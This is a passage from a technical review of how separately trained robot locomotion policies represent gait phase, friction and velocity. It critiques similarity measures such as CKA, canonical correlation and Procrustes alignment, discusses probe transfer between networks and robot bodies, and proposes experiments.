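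The two robots may differ because their sensor readings differed in quality. ANYmal's simulated sensors gave joint angles and speeds every 20 ms with modest noise, so the phase was easy to read from them. Storing the phase is more useful when readings are late or missing. This is a conjecture, since the two studies also differ in robot, training and method. Training several seeds of one policy with good sensor readings, and several with late or missing ones, would test it.

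Three interventions separate a stored phase from a sensed one:

| Intervention | If the phase is stored | If the phase comes from the sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the recurrent state at its average, leave the sensors on | The rhythm breaks down | The robot keeps walking |
| Hold the sensor readings constant, leave the recurrent state free | The activity keeps cycling | The activity settles at a fixed point |
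| Replay sensor readings that suddenly jump ahead by a quarter of a stride | The activity keeps its old timing, at least for a while | The activity jumps with the readings |

The most direct test for a stored phase is to hold the sensor readings constant while keeping the walking command on. The researcher should also stop any gait clock and, if the policy receives its previous action, freeze that input, because a rhythm can otherwise pass from output to input without being stored in the recurrent state. The network can run without the simulated body, so it doesn't matter that a real robot might fall under these conditions.

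The jump in the replayed readings is the best test for whether a network combines a stored phase with current sensor readings. Suppose a network corrects half of any mismatch between its stored phase and the sensed phase in each stride. After a jump of 0.25 strides, the mismatch would be 0.125 strides after one stride, 0.063 after two and 0.031 after three. A network that reads phase only from the current sensors would adjust within one step, and one with a free-running clock would never adjust.

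Present evidence suggests that contact phase in the ANYmal controller at least partly reflects the input, because the robot can walk even when its recurrent state doesn't change. The recurrent state also affects the rhythm, but no published test shows that it could maintain the rhythm by itself during walking. The LSTM on the low-cost quadruped, however, appears to store a phase and correct it with feedback. In policies that receive a clock, engineers supply the phase, so finding a loop in the activations adds little information.

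Two seeds could therefore produce almost identical loops even if one network relies on memory and the other on its joint sensors. The number of strides each network takes to adjust to the jump would show this difference, and can be compared between a biped and a quadruped without matching their units.

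## Comparing separately trained networks directly

Separately trained recurrent networks can form similar-looking loops, but a plot shows only two or three dimensions of a layer.

Researchers have three standard tools for a closer comparison. Linear CKA and canonical correlation score the similarity of two whole layers, and orthogonal Procrustes alignment maps one layer's activations onto the other's. Let $H_A$ and $H_B$ hold the activations of networks A and B, with one row per recorded moment, one column per unit and the column means subtracted. All three methods need paired data, meaning that row $i$ must come from the same moment in both matrices.

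### Scores for whole layers

Linear CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert H_B^\top H_A\rVert_F^2}{\lVert H_A^\top H_A\rVert_F\,\lVert H_B^\top H_B\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared covariances between every unit of A and every unit of B, up to a constant factor. The denominator scales the result so that a network scores 1 against any rotated copy of itself.

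Because of the squaring, the directions with the most variance dominate the score. Suppose 99% of each network's variance lies along one direction that follows the gait, and this gait signal is the same in both. The remaining 1% is friction in A and something unrelated in B. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{0.99^2}{0.99^2 + 0.01^2} \approx 0.9999.$$

The CKA score would be only 0.0001 higher, at 1, if both networks encoded friction. That difference is far too small to notice, so a CKA near 1 is no evidence that two walking policies both encode friction.

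A low CKA score can also be misleading. Suppose two networks share a signal that makes up 10% of each one's variance, and the other 90% is unrelated. Their CKA is then $0.1^2/(0.9^2+0.1^2) \approx 0.012$, even though a probe could read the shared signal from either network.

Regressing gait phase and command out of both sets of activations before computing CKA helps. In the first example, doing so lowers the score from 0.9999 to 0. In *Mind the Phase*, Tommaselli, Godoy and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with a different summary of legged policies, the effective rank of the network's Jacobian (roughly, how many independent directions its matrix of derivatives has). Computing the rank separately for each part of the gait cycle revealed structure that a single overall value hid.

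Canonical correlation analysis ignores how much variance a direction has. It finds the weighted sum of A's units and the weighted sum of B's units that correlate most strongly, then looks for further pairs that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. If $\Sigma_A$ and $\Sigma_B$ are the covariance matrices of the two layers and $\Sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance between them, the correlations are the singular values of

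$$\Sigma_A^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_{AB}\,\Sigma_B^{-1/2}.$$

In the gait and friction example, the canonical correlations are 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.5, so the mismatch is obvious. However, a direction containing only noise counts as much as the gait. Canonical correlation also needs a lot of data. With two 256-unit layers and only 400 rows, at least 113 of the 256 correlations equal 1 whatever the networks compute, because there are too few rows to constrain the weighted sums. Even a long recording may contain too few independent rows.

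Canonical correlation and CKA can give widely different scores for the same networks. In *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers from different seeds with the same method. Pairs of these networks averaged 0.51 on canonical correlation and 0.83 on CKA.

CKA also has a baseline above zero. According to *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026), its expected value after one network's rows have been randomly reordered is exactly

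$$\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_A\,\mathrm{PR}_B}}{n-1}, \qquad \mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of rows and the $\lambda_i$ are the variances of a layer's principal components. The participation ratio PR is an effective number of directions. Two unrelated layers with participation ratios of 10 score about 0.10 on 100 rows and 0.001 on 10,000.

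### Carrying a probe from one network to the other

Neither score can tell an engineer whether a friction probe fitted to A will work on B. For that, the engineer needs an alignment map. Orthogonal Procrustes alignment finds the rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, that brings B's activations closest to A's:

$$R = \arg\min_{O^\top O = I}\; \lVert H_B O - H_A\rVert_F^2.$$

Only one term of the expanded square depends on $O$, so the task is to maximize the trace of $O^\top H_B^\top H_A$. If the singular value decomposition of $H_B^\top H_A$ is $USV^\top$, the solution is $R = UV^\top$.

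Take the earlier two-unit network with activations $(v, s)$ and its rotated twin with $(-s, v)$. If $v$ and $s$ are uncorrelated and have equal variance, $H_B^\top H_A$ is proportional to

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

which is already a rotation, so $R$ is this matrix. At $v = 0.8$ and $s = 0.1$, it turns B's activations $(-0.1, 0.8)$ into $(0.8, 0.1)$. A's velocity probe then returns 0.8 m/s instead of −0.1.

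Researchers often fit an unrestricted linear map by least squares instead, $M = (H_B^\top H_B)^{-1}H_B^\top H_A$. It fits at least as well as the rotation, but it makes the transfer test much easier to pass. If $w$ holds the weights of A's probe, the carried probe's predictions are

$$H_B M w = H_B\,(H_B^\top H_B)^{-1}H_B^\top\,(H_A w).$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary regression of A's probe output on B's activations. If A's probe is accurate, its output is close to the true friction, so fitting the map amounts to training a new friction probe on B. This is true even without friction labels, because A's activations contain the same information. Success on similar data therefore adds little to the finding that friction can be decoded from both networks.

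A rotation preserves all distances, so it cannot undo the rescaling of a single coordinate. Suppose B is the squeezed network, with activations $(0.01v, s)$. The least-squares map multiplies the first coordinate by 100, and the probe transfers perfectly. Procrustes returns the identity, so the transferred probe outputs $0.01v$, which correlates perfectly with velocity but has an $R^2$ of only 0.02. A transfer study should report both maps, because the linear map tests for shared information and the rotation also tests for shared geometry. The linear map is more informative when it is tested under different conditions from those used to fit it, because a signal that merely correlates with friction on slopes may not correlate with it on stairs.

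Relative representations avoid fitting a map. Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2024), in *R3L*, applied them to agents that learn from images. The researcher picks $k$ anchor states $a_1, \dots, a_k$ and describes any other state $x$ by how similar its activations are to those of each anchor:

$$r(x) = \big(\cos(h(x), h(a_1)),\; \dots,\; \cos(h(x), h(a_k))\big).$$

Rotating or uniformly rescaling the activations leaves every cosine unchanged, so if B's activations are a rotated copy of A's, a probe fitted to A's relative representation works on B's without refitting. This method also needs paired data, because each anchor must be the same state for both networks.

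### Finding states to pair

Two networks trained the same way from different random seeds can be run on the same recording. Recurrent networks need the whole sequence from the start so that their internal states reflect the same history.

If the policies have different sensors, the researcher must also compute both sets of observations from each logged simulator state, for example proprioception alone for a blind policy and proprioception plus terrain heights for another. *Perception Stitching* pairs data for robot arms with different cameras by replaying recorded trajectories in front of the second set of cameras. *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching* replays the same actions in two versions of a video game, which works only if the game is deterministic and both versions start from the same random seed. For walking, logging complete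 simulator states is safer than replaying actions, because a tiny difference at one footfall can grow over the following steps.

Two different bodies have no states in common, so their controllers' activations can't be paired by state. They can be paired by gait phase, but then the networks will match on phase automatically. Both sets of activations go round a loop once per stride, so a map from one set to the other will line up the loops even if the networks share nothing else.

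*What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* documents a similar artifact in game-playing agents, where CKA was measuring elapsed time. The paper compared one network's activations on 1,024 frames from training levels with its activations on 1,024 different frames from new levels. CKA was far above the shuffled baseline, although the paired frames had only their time step in common. Pairing training frames with other training frames at the same time steps gave the same value, and shuffling one side reduced it by a factor of 5.6 to 7.0 in one game.

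For walking, a better baseline is to shuffle rows only among moments with the same phase and command. When two networks trained from different seeds are compared on the same recording, any score above this baseline reflects agreement on something other than phase and command. When networks for two different bodies are compared by pairing moments on phase and command alone, the rows within each group are already matched at random, so the score should not exceed the baseline.

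If the two bodies are also matched on friction, any two networks from which friction can be decoded will automatically agree on it. A researcher could instead match only on phase, speed and slope, then test whether a friction probe trained on one network works on the other. If it does, that is strong evidence of agreement, because friction was not used in the pairing. A failed transfer would be only weak evidence of disagreement, because the pairs contain no information about which direction in one network corresponds to friction in the other.

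### Reaching arms

*Policy Stitching* (Jian, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports that separately trained policies for simulated robot arms have nearly isometric latents, meaning that a rotation or reflection roughly maps one policy's latents onto another's. Each policy has two modules. The task module receives the state of the task, such as the goal position, and outputs a latent vector. The robot module combines that vector with the joint angles to choose an action.

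In one study, researchers trained policies from four seeds to reach for targets, and also trained policies for three versions of a seven-joint arm: the normal one, one with its third joint locked and one with its fifth joint locked. They plotted the latents in two dimensions and colored them by target direction. The color groups kept roughly the same arrangement across plots, apart from rotations and reflections.

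Jian and colleagues also compared the latents without rotating them. With a 128-number latent, the average cosine distance between two networks' latents for the same state was 0.75 across seeds and 0.76 across arms, where 0 means the same direction and 1 a right angle. These distances show that the raw coordinates differ, but not that a rotation would align them. The evidence for near-isometry is the plots of principal components, and Jian and colleagues caution that such plots can look quite different even when the underlying data are similar. The four groups of targets also form a simple layout, which many maps far from isometric would preserve.

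The arms were easier to compare than walking robots are. The goal position is an input to the task module and means the same for every arm, so the researchers could give all the networks identical states. A blind walking policy has to infer friction from its own joint movements. The three arms were also much more alike than a humanoid and a quadruped.

When Jian and colleagues trained the policies on relative representations, the cosine distances fell to about 0.01. On a real arm, a policy assembled from two separately trained halves then pushed a cube to its goal in 8 of 20 trials, but it never succeeded without relative representations. This shows that engineers can train networks to be compatible, though it is not evidence that ordinary training makes them so.

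### Image encoders and controllers from different agents

*Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching* uses an affine map (a linear map plus a constant offset) to connect one agent's encoder to another's controller, and neither agent needs special training. In a car-racing game with green grass, agents assembled from networks trained with different seeds scored 822 on average, compared with 175 without the map.

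The same method did much worse in a game about landing a spacecraft. At normal gravity, the assembled agents averaged 8 to 52 points, while ordinary agents averaged about 190 to 220. Yet in both games the mapped latents of matching frames had average cosine similarities of about 0.92 to 0.99. The paper suggests that landing is sensitive to small errors in the latent, which can send the spacecraft off course and make it crash. Walking is probably more like landing than racing, since a badly placed foot can make a robot fall.

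High cosines may also overstate the match. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) gives a baseline for the average cosine between two agents' output embeddings. This baseline is the cosine expected from random pairs, which equals the inner product of the two mean normalized embeddings. The same calculation applies to latents. If the normalized latents of both networks have the same mean vector, of length 0.95, randomly paired frames will have an average cosine of 0.90. An affine map tends to bring the means together, so the cosines of 0.92 to 0.99 should be compared with this baseline.

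### Legged bodies and humanoid motions

*On the Effect of Pre-training for Transformer in Different Modality* (Takagi, 2022) found much less agreement on tasks closer to walking. Takagi trained transformers to predict actions for HalfCheetah, Walker2D and Hopper, a simulated one-legged body. One model started from a language model's weights, another from an image model's weights and a third from random weights. All three then trained on the same recordings, but CKA between them stayed low across their layers.

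The model that started from image weights barely worked, scoring 1.3 to 4.3 on a scale where random behavior scores 0 and an expert scores 100. Only the other two can therefore be compared as working controllers. They scored 48.4 and 48.6 on HalfCheetah, so two controllers can perform about equally well and still have low CKA.

However, the low CKA doesn't show that they encode velocity differently. A few high-variance directions left over from language training could lower the score, as the unrelated 90% did in the earlier example. The comparison also didn't include a pair that differed only in seed, so it can't separate the effect of the starting weights from ordinary variation between runs.

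*Modeling and Understanding Neural Weights of Humanoid Policies with Diffusion* (2026) compares policies trained with different seeds to make a humanoid perform particular motions. It applies CKA to weights rather than activations, using the 58 weights that connect each of the 128 first-layer units to the robot's joint positions and speeds. Policies trained on the same motion with different seeds scored 0.92 to 0.94, policies for different motions scored 0.69 to 0.82, and random weights scored about 0.5. The units of different networks were not simply reordered copies of one another.

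Networks trained on the same motion from different seeds therefore seem to combine joint readings in similar ways in the first layer. This makes a shared estimate of velocity more plausible, because later layers would start from similar combinations. But the weights alone don't show what the network computes from those readings, and estimating friction would require combining evidence over time.

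### Transformers that differ by a rotation

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) studied nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model, trained from different random seeds, and ten much smaller transformers trained to check brackets. The study used sparse autoencoders, networks that describe activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. In most layers, an autoencoder trained on one Pythia copy reconstructed another copy's activations less accurately than a constant guess would. After a Procrustes rotation fitted to a single batch of data, the same autoencoder explained 85% to 99% of the variance.

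The fitted rotations were statistically indistinguishable from uniformly random ones. McCann takes this to mean that the seeds compute the same function in randomly rotated coordinates. But Procrustes alignment would probably also return a random-looking rotation for two unrelated networks that started from independent random weights. Evidence for shared features has to come from how well the activations match after rotation.

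Reconstruction is a weak test of that match, because an autoencoder can reconstruct data well without any matching features. In the bracket-checking model, random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations scored 0.94 to 0.98. A stronger test is whether each feature is active at the same moments in both seeds. In Pythia, rotation raised the average correlation between a feature's activity in two seeds from almost zero to between 0.25 and 0.44, so much of the activity of individual features still differed.

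Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with random rotations. Before any alignment, features from separately trained autoencoders matched features in the other seed's dictionary with an average cosine above 0.9. If the seeds' coordinates differed by a random rotation, the best match among 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.16. One possible explanation is that the autoencoders started from the same random weights and their dictionaries changed little during training.

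McCann also tested steering, adding a vector to a network's activations to change its output. When steering vectors from one Pythia seed were applied to another without rotation, they disturbed the output 1.8 to 10 times as much as in the seed they came from. In *Features of SAEs are universal*, his own account of the work, better steering with rotated vectors is only a prediction, so evidence for a shared causal role is still missing.

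Walking policies trained from different seeds may have similar geometry, but there is less reason to expect a random rotation between them than between transformers. A transformer's layers pass information through a running sum of activations, and rotating the coordinates of that sum leaves the output unchanged if the surrounding weights are adjusted to match. An ELU layer in a walking policy allows only a reordering of its units if the output is to stay the same.

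### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies compare different kinds of networks and use different measures. The reaching policies all learned a simple task from the same inputs, while Takagi's models began with very different weights. A plot of two principal components hides most differences between two layers, and CKA can be low because of variance unrelated to the task. Applying one measure to all these networks might reduce the disagreement.

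Separately trained networks can also differ internally because they learn different policies. In Jian and colleagues' smallest networks, runs that got stuck at about 90% success typically had different latents from those that reached about 100%. *From Plato to Aristotle* describes agents with a very narrow layer that initially favored different actions and developed different interference between features. It concludes that agreement between seeds can depend on the policies they reach. Two walking controllers might therefore differ internally because one learned to trot and the other to bound, so a researcher should compare their gaits before comparing their activations.

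### A full test for two walking policies

No published study appears to have fitted a probe to one walking policy and tested it on another trained independently, let alone steered both along matching directions. The experiment would take fairly little compute. Rudin and colleagues trained a policy for uneven ground in twenty minutes, so training five seeds of a similar policy would take under two hours.

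For two blind policies, A and B, on the same quadruped, it could go as follows:

1. **Record.** Let A control half of the simulated robots and B the other half. Give each robot its own friction value between 0.2 and 1.0, and include flat ground, slopes, rough ground and stairs. Feed every robot's observations to both networks from the start of the episode.
2. **Fit a probe in A.** Use some of the robots to fit a friction probe, and continue only if it beats the baselines on other robots. Fit a separate probe to B for comparison.
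3. **Fit the alignment map.** Use different robots, only flat ground and slopes, and only friction values between 0.4 and 0.8. Fit both a rotation and a ridge-regression map, without friction labels.
4. **Test the carried probe in B.** Score it on rough ground and stairs, with friction below 0.4 or above 0.8. Report both $R^2$ and correlation, since a difference in scale lowers only the first.
5. **Steer both networks.** Push each along its friction direction and compare how the robots' movements change.

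The friction values below 0.4 matter most in the fourth step, because even B's own probe may fail where no foot slips.

The carried probe also needs the usual baselines. The researcher should repeat the third and fourth steps with the raw observation history in place of B's activations, and then with the activations of an untrained copy of B. Fitting the map after shuffling rows within the same phase and command shows how well the carried probe can perform from those two variables alone.

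Suppose B's own probe has an $R^2$ of 0.60, the carried probe 0.45 and the best control 0.25. The carried probe's score is then $(0.45-0.25)/(0.60-0.25) = 57\%$ of the way from the control's score to that of B's own probe. This would suggest that the networks encode friction in partly the same way.

For the steering step, the probe's weights are not the right direction to push. They show how to read friction from the layer, while the push should imitate how the activations move when friction changes. The researcher can take A's average activations at friction 0.2, subtract those at 0.8 for the same phase and command, and call the result $\delta_A$. Since $H_B R$ approximates $H_A$, the matching push in B is

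$$\delta_B = \delta_A R^\top,$$

with both written as row vectors. The researcher then adds $\delta_A$ to A and $\delta_B$ to B while the robots walk on ground with a friction of 0.8. If both networks use the direction as an estimate of friction, both robots should start to walk as they do on slippery ground, perhaps with less sideways force on their feet. Because the robots have the same twelve joints, the researcher can also compare the changes in joint targets directly. Pushes of the same size in random directions show how much of the effect is a general reaction to disturbance.

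Probe transfer and steering may give different results. If the probe transfers but neither robot reacts to steering, both networks encode friction in a similar form but don't use it in that layer. If only A reacts, both networks encode friction similarly, but only A's uses it there. An engineer who only wants to monitor friction may need only probe transfer, whereas one who wants to correct a controller's estimate also needs the steering result.

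Testing one pair of networks would not be enough to draw conclusions about training in general. Five seeds give ten pairs, but only five independent networks. Each network appears in four of the ten pairs, so a single unusual seed can spoil 40% of the results. Suppose each pair's score is the sum of an independent contribution from each of its two networks, with variance $\sigma^2$. The average over all ten pairs then has a variance of

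$$5 \times \left(\tfrac{4}{10}\right)^2\sigma^2 = 0.8\,\sigma^2.$$

Ten independent pairs would have a variance of $0.2\,\sigma^2$, so treating the pairs as independent gives a standard error at most about half its true size. The researcher should calculate uncertainty by leaving out one seed at a time, along with all its pairs, and report the results for each seed.

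## Networks shared between bodies, and transfer from one body to another

A humanoid and a quadruped have no states in common, so there are no natural pairs of activations for fitting an alignment map between their controllers. Training a single network to control both robots avoids this problem because both then use the same hidden units. A probe fitted to activations from one robot can run unchanged on activations from the other.

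If the probe worked on both, one code could apparently serve several bodies. That wouldn't show that separately trained networks develop the same code, because in a shared network every body's training data adjusts the same weights. Pan and colleagues probed two separate policies, one for each body, so shared weights couldn't have led both policies to the same code.

Using the same network weights for different bodies doesn't guarantee a shared code either. Suppose two hidden units hold $(v, 0)$ when a quadruped walks at velocity $v$ and $(0, v)$ when a biped does. A probe fitted to data from both robots can recover velocity perfectly with weights $(1, 1)$, even though the network encodes velocity separately for each body. A ridge probe fitted to the quadruped alone gives the second unit no weight, so it returns 0 for every biped. A test for a shared code should therefore fit the probe on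 some bodies and score it on others.

### One policy for many robots

Bohlinger, Czechmanowski and colleagues (2024), in *One Policy to Run Them All*, trained one policy on 16 simulated robots: nine quadrupeds, five humanoids, a biped and a hexapod. The lightest weighs 0.2 kg and has 8 joints, and the heaviest weighs 93 kg and has 24. The network, called the Unified Robot Morphology Architecture, receives a description $d_j$ of each joint (its position on the body, rotation axis, torque limit and so on) along with its current readings $o_j$. It combines the joints into one vector of fixed length,

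$$\bar z = \sum_j w(d_j) \odot f(o_j),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The weights $w(d_j)$ sum to 1 over the entries of the vector, so a joint's description determines which entries receive its readings. A core network, the same for all robots, combines $\bar z$ with readings from the feet and the body into an action latent. A decoder then uses that latent and each joint's description to compute the joint's target angle.

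When Bohlinger and colleagues trained a policy on 15 robots and left out the Unitree A1, the policy could still control the A1. A policy trained only on the A1 was clearly worse after 100 million steps and caught up only with much longer training. The transfer to the A1 is evidence against the idea that the network keeps a separate code for every robot, since an unseen robot would have no code of its own. But the network could have used its code for the Unitree Go1, which was in the training set and is within 0.2 kg of the A1's mass and 3 cm of its length.

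Ai, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion*, extended this design to 1,012 generated humanoids, quadrupeds and hexapods. They trained a separate expert for each robot by reinforcement learning, then trained one student policy to imitate about 800 of the experts. The student also controlled a real quadruped and a real humanoid that were not in its training set.

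To see how the student organizes bodies, Ai and colleagues plotted its action latents with t-SNE, which places similar vectors close together on a two-dimensional map. The latents clustered by class of robot, and within each class by the number of knee joints. They found less clear patterns across classes. These clusters are to be expected, because the network receives the robot's mass, dimensions and number of joints as inputs. The maps are meant to compare robots rather than moments in a stride, so they don't show whether the latents encode velocity or contact.

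The experts may be more useful than the student for studying independent training. They are roughly a thousand separately trained policies for related bodies, all with the same reward terms and, within each class, the same training settings. A researcher could fit a probe to each expert and check whether policies for similar bodies encode velocity in more similar ways. That test would need far more networks than most laboratories train.

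A newer shared policy looks like the best place to test probe transfer between bodies. *PolyMorph* (Oh, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trained one network on bipeds, tripeds and quadrupeds weighing 11 to 135 kg. The same gated recurrent unit (GRU) summarizes the history of body tilt, turning rate and joint readings for every robot. A transformer processes the description and recent readings of each joint, and a decoder combines both outputs with the velocity command. On a 50 m outdoor route, the policy completed all 20 trials on four legs, 27 of 30 on three and 9 of 10 on two. All three failures on three legs occurred in a configuration not in the training set.

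Oh and colleagues used t-SNE on the transformer's output and found clusters by number of legs and body structure. The GRU would be more interesting to probe, because its inputs include neither body velocity nor foot contact. It also doesn't receive the velocity command directly, although it does receive the previous joint targets, which partly reflect that command. A researcher could fit a velocity probe while the quadruped Raibo2 walks on four legs and test it while the robot walks on two. Since the leg length stays the same, speed in metres per second and speed scaled by leg length would differ only by a constant factor.

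Which variables a network has to infer depends on its inputs, and these vary between designs:

| Network | Bodies in training | Body velocity | Foot contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy of Bohlinger and colleagues | 16 robots with two, four or six legs | Not an input | Input |
| Student policy of Ai and colleagues | About 800 generated robots | Input | Not an input |
| Policy of Oh and colleagues | Bipeds, tripeds and quadrupeds | Not an input | Not an input |
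| *Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* | Eight quadrupeds | Input | Not an input |

Shared networks are being trained on many more bodies. *Multi-Embodiment Locomotion at Scale with extreme Embodiment Randomization* (2025) trained a successor of Bohlinger and colleagues' network on 50 robots with up to 10 million variations. The successor no longer receives foot readings, because many robots have no contact sensors, so it must also infer contact.

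### A predictive model of eight quadrupeds

*Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* has the most detailed analysis of a network shared between walking robots. The network learns to predict what each robot will sense next and how much reward it will get, and a policy learns to walk inside those predictions. The model has a recurrent state $h_t$, which carries memory, and a stochastic state $z_t$, which it samples at each step using the current observation $o_t$:

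$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, \mu), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t, \mu).$$

Here $a_{t-1}$ is the last action and $\mu$ is a list of ten numbers describing the body. According to the appendix, $h_t$ encodes the robot's identity and its motion, while $z_t$ encodes only the motion.

The researchers recorded 4,096 pairs of states from each robot, plotted them along their leading principal components, and colored the points by robot or by forward speed. The eight robots formed separate clusters in the plot of $h_t$ but mixed in a single cloud in the plot of $z_t$. Speed changed smoothly within each cluster and across the cloud. The appendix calls this a probing analysis, but the researchers examined the plots without fitting a regression or a classifier. When they plotted $h_t$ and $z_t$ together, the two plotted components captured only 7.9% of the variance.

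They did calculate two numbers for $z_t$. Differences between robots account for 9.8% of its variance. The silhouette score, which is near 0 for overlapping clusters and 1 for well separated ones, is 0.033. The appendix concludes that $z_t$ contains almost no information about which robot is walking, but these numbers don't rule it out. Suppose 10% of a state's variance depends only on which of eight equally distinct robots is walking, and the other 90% is spread evenly over 90 directions that depend only on motion. Typical distances, in units of the state's total standard deviation, are then

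$$\sqrt{2 \times 0.9} \approx 1.34 \;\text{ within a robot}, \qquad \sqrt{2 \times 0.9 + 2 \times 0.1 \times \tfrac{8}{7}} \approx 1.42 \;\text{ between robots}.$$

The silhouette score is $(1.42 - 1.34)/1.42 \approx 0.06$, yet a linear classifier could identify the robot every time. Fitting a classifier to $z_t$ would have shown whether the robot can be identified from it.

The clusters in $h_t$ arise because the model receives $\mu$ at every step, and $\mu$ is constant for each robot, so it shifts the recurrent state in a different fixed direction for each one. An untrained network with the same inputs would probably form eight clusters too. The smooth speed gradients show that the model retained body velocity, which it receives as a slightly noisy input and is trained to reconstruct.

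The plot of $z_t$ is still the best hint here of a common code. Because the robots overlap in that plot, a speed gradient across the whole cloud suggests that roughly the same direction in $z_t$ corresponds to forward speed for all of them. In $h_t$, each cluster's gradient could point in a different direction. Fitting a velocity probe to seven robots and testing it on the eighth would measure how well the probe transfers in each state. Even a good score would be weaker evidence of a common code than in a blind policy, because the model receives velocity from all eight robots in the same input slot and units.

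A version trained without $\mu$ learned to stay upright but earned less reward than the full model. Clusters in that version would be more informative, because its information about the body could only have come from how the body moved, but the appendix covers only the full model.

Performance on unseen robots is stronger evidence that the model shares something useful between bodies. After training on the other seven robots, it kept the Go1 walking for an average of 974 out of 1,000 steps. A policy trained specifically for the Go1 kept it walking for 996 steps, and an ordinary policy trained on the same seven robots with the same $\mu$ kept it walking for 602. The proposed explanation for the model's advantage over the ordinary policy is that the equations of motion change smoothly with limb length and mass, whereas the best gait may change abruptly. If that is right, shared physical variables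 may be easier to find in predictive models than in policies.

In another test, the researchers altered each number in $\mu$ by up to 20%. The model kept 71% to 82% of its episode length on three unseen robots, while the ordinary policy kept 33% to 42%. They attribute this to $z_t$, which captures the robot's actual behavior from sensor readings. But to correct a wrong description of the body, $z_t$ would need some information about the real body, which fits poorly with the claim that it encodes only motion.

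The model provides no evidence about terrain or friction. The robots walked on flat ground, and although the text mentions friction variation, the listed range for static friction is 0.8 to 0.8.

### Transfer between 29 robots

A different approach is to move part of a trained network to another body and test whether it helps. *Neither Morphological Similarity nor Data Diversity Governs Policy Transfer Across Robot Bodies* (2026) tested this on 29 simulated robots. Each policy has an encoder and an output head specific to its robot, with a core between them. The study freezes the core of a source robot's policy and trains a new encoder and head for it on 30 demonstrations from the target robot. The transfer gain is this policy's success rate minus that of the same network trained from scratch on the same demonstrations.

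The distance between two robots is the Euclidean distance between their normalized values on 13 features, such as mass, number of joints, workspace volume and type of base. If similar bodies transfer better, the gain from transfer should fall as this distance rises.

Over all 812 ordered pairs, distance did not predict gain. Their rank correlation was 0.039, with a 95% interval from −0.034 to 0.110. Transfer also helped little. Average success was 35.4% with a transferred core and 34.6% from scratch, and the median gain was zero. For a given target, success varied less between source robots than would be expected from the noise in 50 test episodes. The main finding is that the choice of source hardly mattered, so there were no meaningful differences between sources for a similarity measure to predict.

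A related experiment, in which the core came from a policy trained on all the other robots, shows how easily such a study can mislead. A model using all 13 features predicted the gain with a rank correlation of 0.76, but knowing only whether the robot was an arm gave a correlation of 0.83.

The evidence for walking robots is limited. Fourteen of the 29 robots are fixed arms, so only 210 of the 812 pairs connect two legged robots. A separate walking test on four quadrupeds (12 pairs) found a correlation of 0.35, with an interval from −0.31 to 0.82, and could reliably detect only correlations beyond about ±0.73. The work is an unrefereed preprint with one training run per pair in the main experiment, although its code and the result for every pair are reportedly public.

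Even if the result holds up, failed transfer doesn't show that the robots' networks have no variable in common. The new encoder has to convert the target's sensor readings into the coordinates that the source's core uses. If 30 demonstrations are too few to learn that conversion, transfer fails even when both cores compute velocity in the same way. Transfer also gives no gain when a shared variable is easy to learn from 30 demonstrations, because the network trained from scratch learns it too.

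The same null result could occur if every robot's core encoded the same variables, because all sources would then be equally useful and distance would not predict how well a core transfers. A frozen core with random weights would be a helpful control. If it did as well as the transferred cores, the encoder and head would account for all of the performance. If it did worse, the cores from other bodies would contain something useful that they have in common.

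The preprint includes a control in which the source and target are the same body. With five demonstrations, the gain was 12.1 percentage points for the same body and 5.4 for a different one, and the same body did better in all ten seeds. The method can therefore detect a benefit, but this test used only three arms, and the source had already trained on exactly the target's task. According to the preprint, transfer may behave differently in reinforcement learning, which produces most walking policies.

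The preprint also found no benefit from using a greater variety of source robots. With the source data fixed at 60 episodes, using six robots instead of one changed the success rate by −2.6 percentage points (interval −9.2 to 3.4). Ai and colleagues found that more data from 5% of their robots soon stopped helping, while adding robots kept helping. These results may be compatible, because the preprint gave each target robot its own demonstrations, while Ai and colleagues' policy had to control unseen robots without any.

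### Neurons that persist while one robot learns new behaviors

Transfer can also happen within one body, when a robot's controller keeps its network weights from one task to the next. In *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning*, Jhunjhunwala, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk, then to wiggle (turn on the spot), then to bob up and down, and repeated the cycle up to 50 times. At each switch they changed the reward and kept the policy's weights. They interpret the part of the network that changes least as a representation of the robot's body.

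To find that part, they fed the same recorded observations to the policies from successive phases. Within each layer, they linked units whose activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in absolute value and took the largest linked group as the "self". They then matched each unit to its closest counterpart in the next policy. A unit's persistence score is the average of two similarities across the switch, one for its activations and one for its pattern of similarity to other units.

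Over ten seeds, the largest group changed less than the remaining units at each switch, by an average of 16.9 percentage points. The group settled at about 80 of 150 units in the first layer and 30 in the second. In eight control runs that trained only walking, the largest group stayed small and the gap was much narrower.

The supplement reports a p-value of about $10^{-5956}$ for the gap, but that calculation treats the 916 switches as independent observations. They come from only ten runs, and each policy inherits its weights from the previous one. The gap is still clear under a stricter calculation. The standard deviation across switches is 3.1 points, so even if every switch within a run gave the same result, the standard error would be about $3.1/\sqrt{10} \approx 1$ point.

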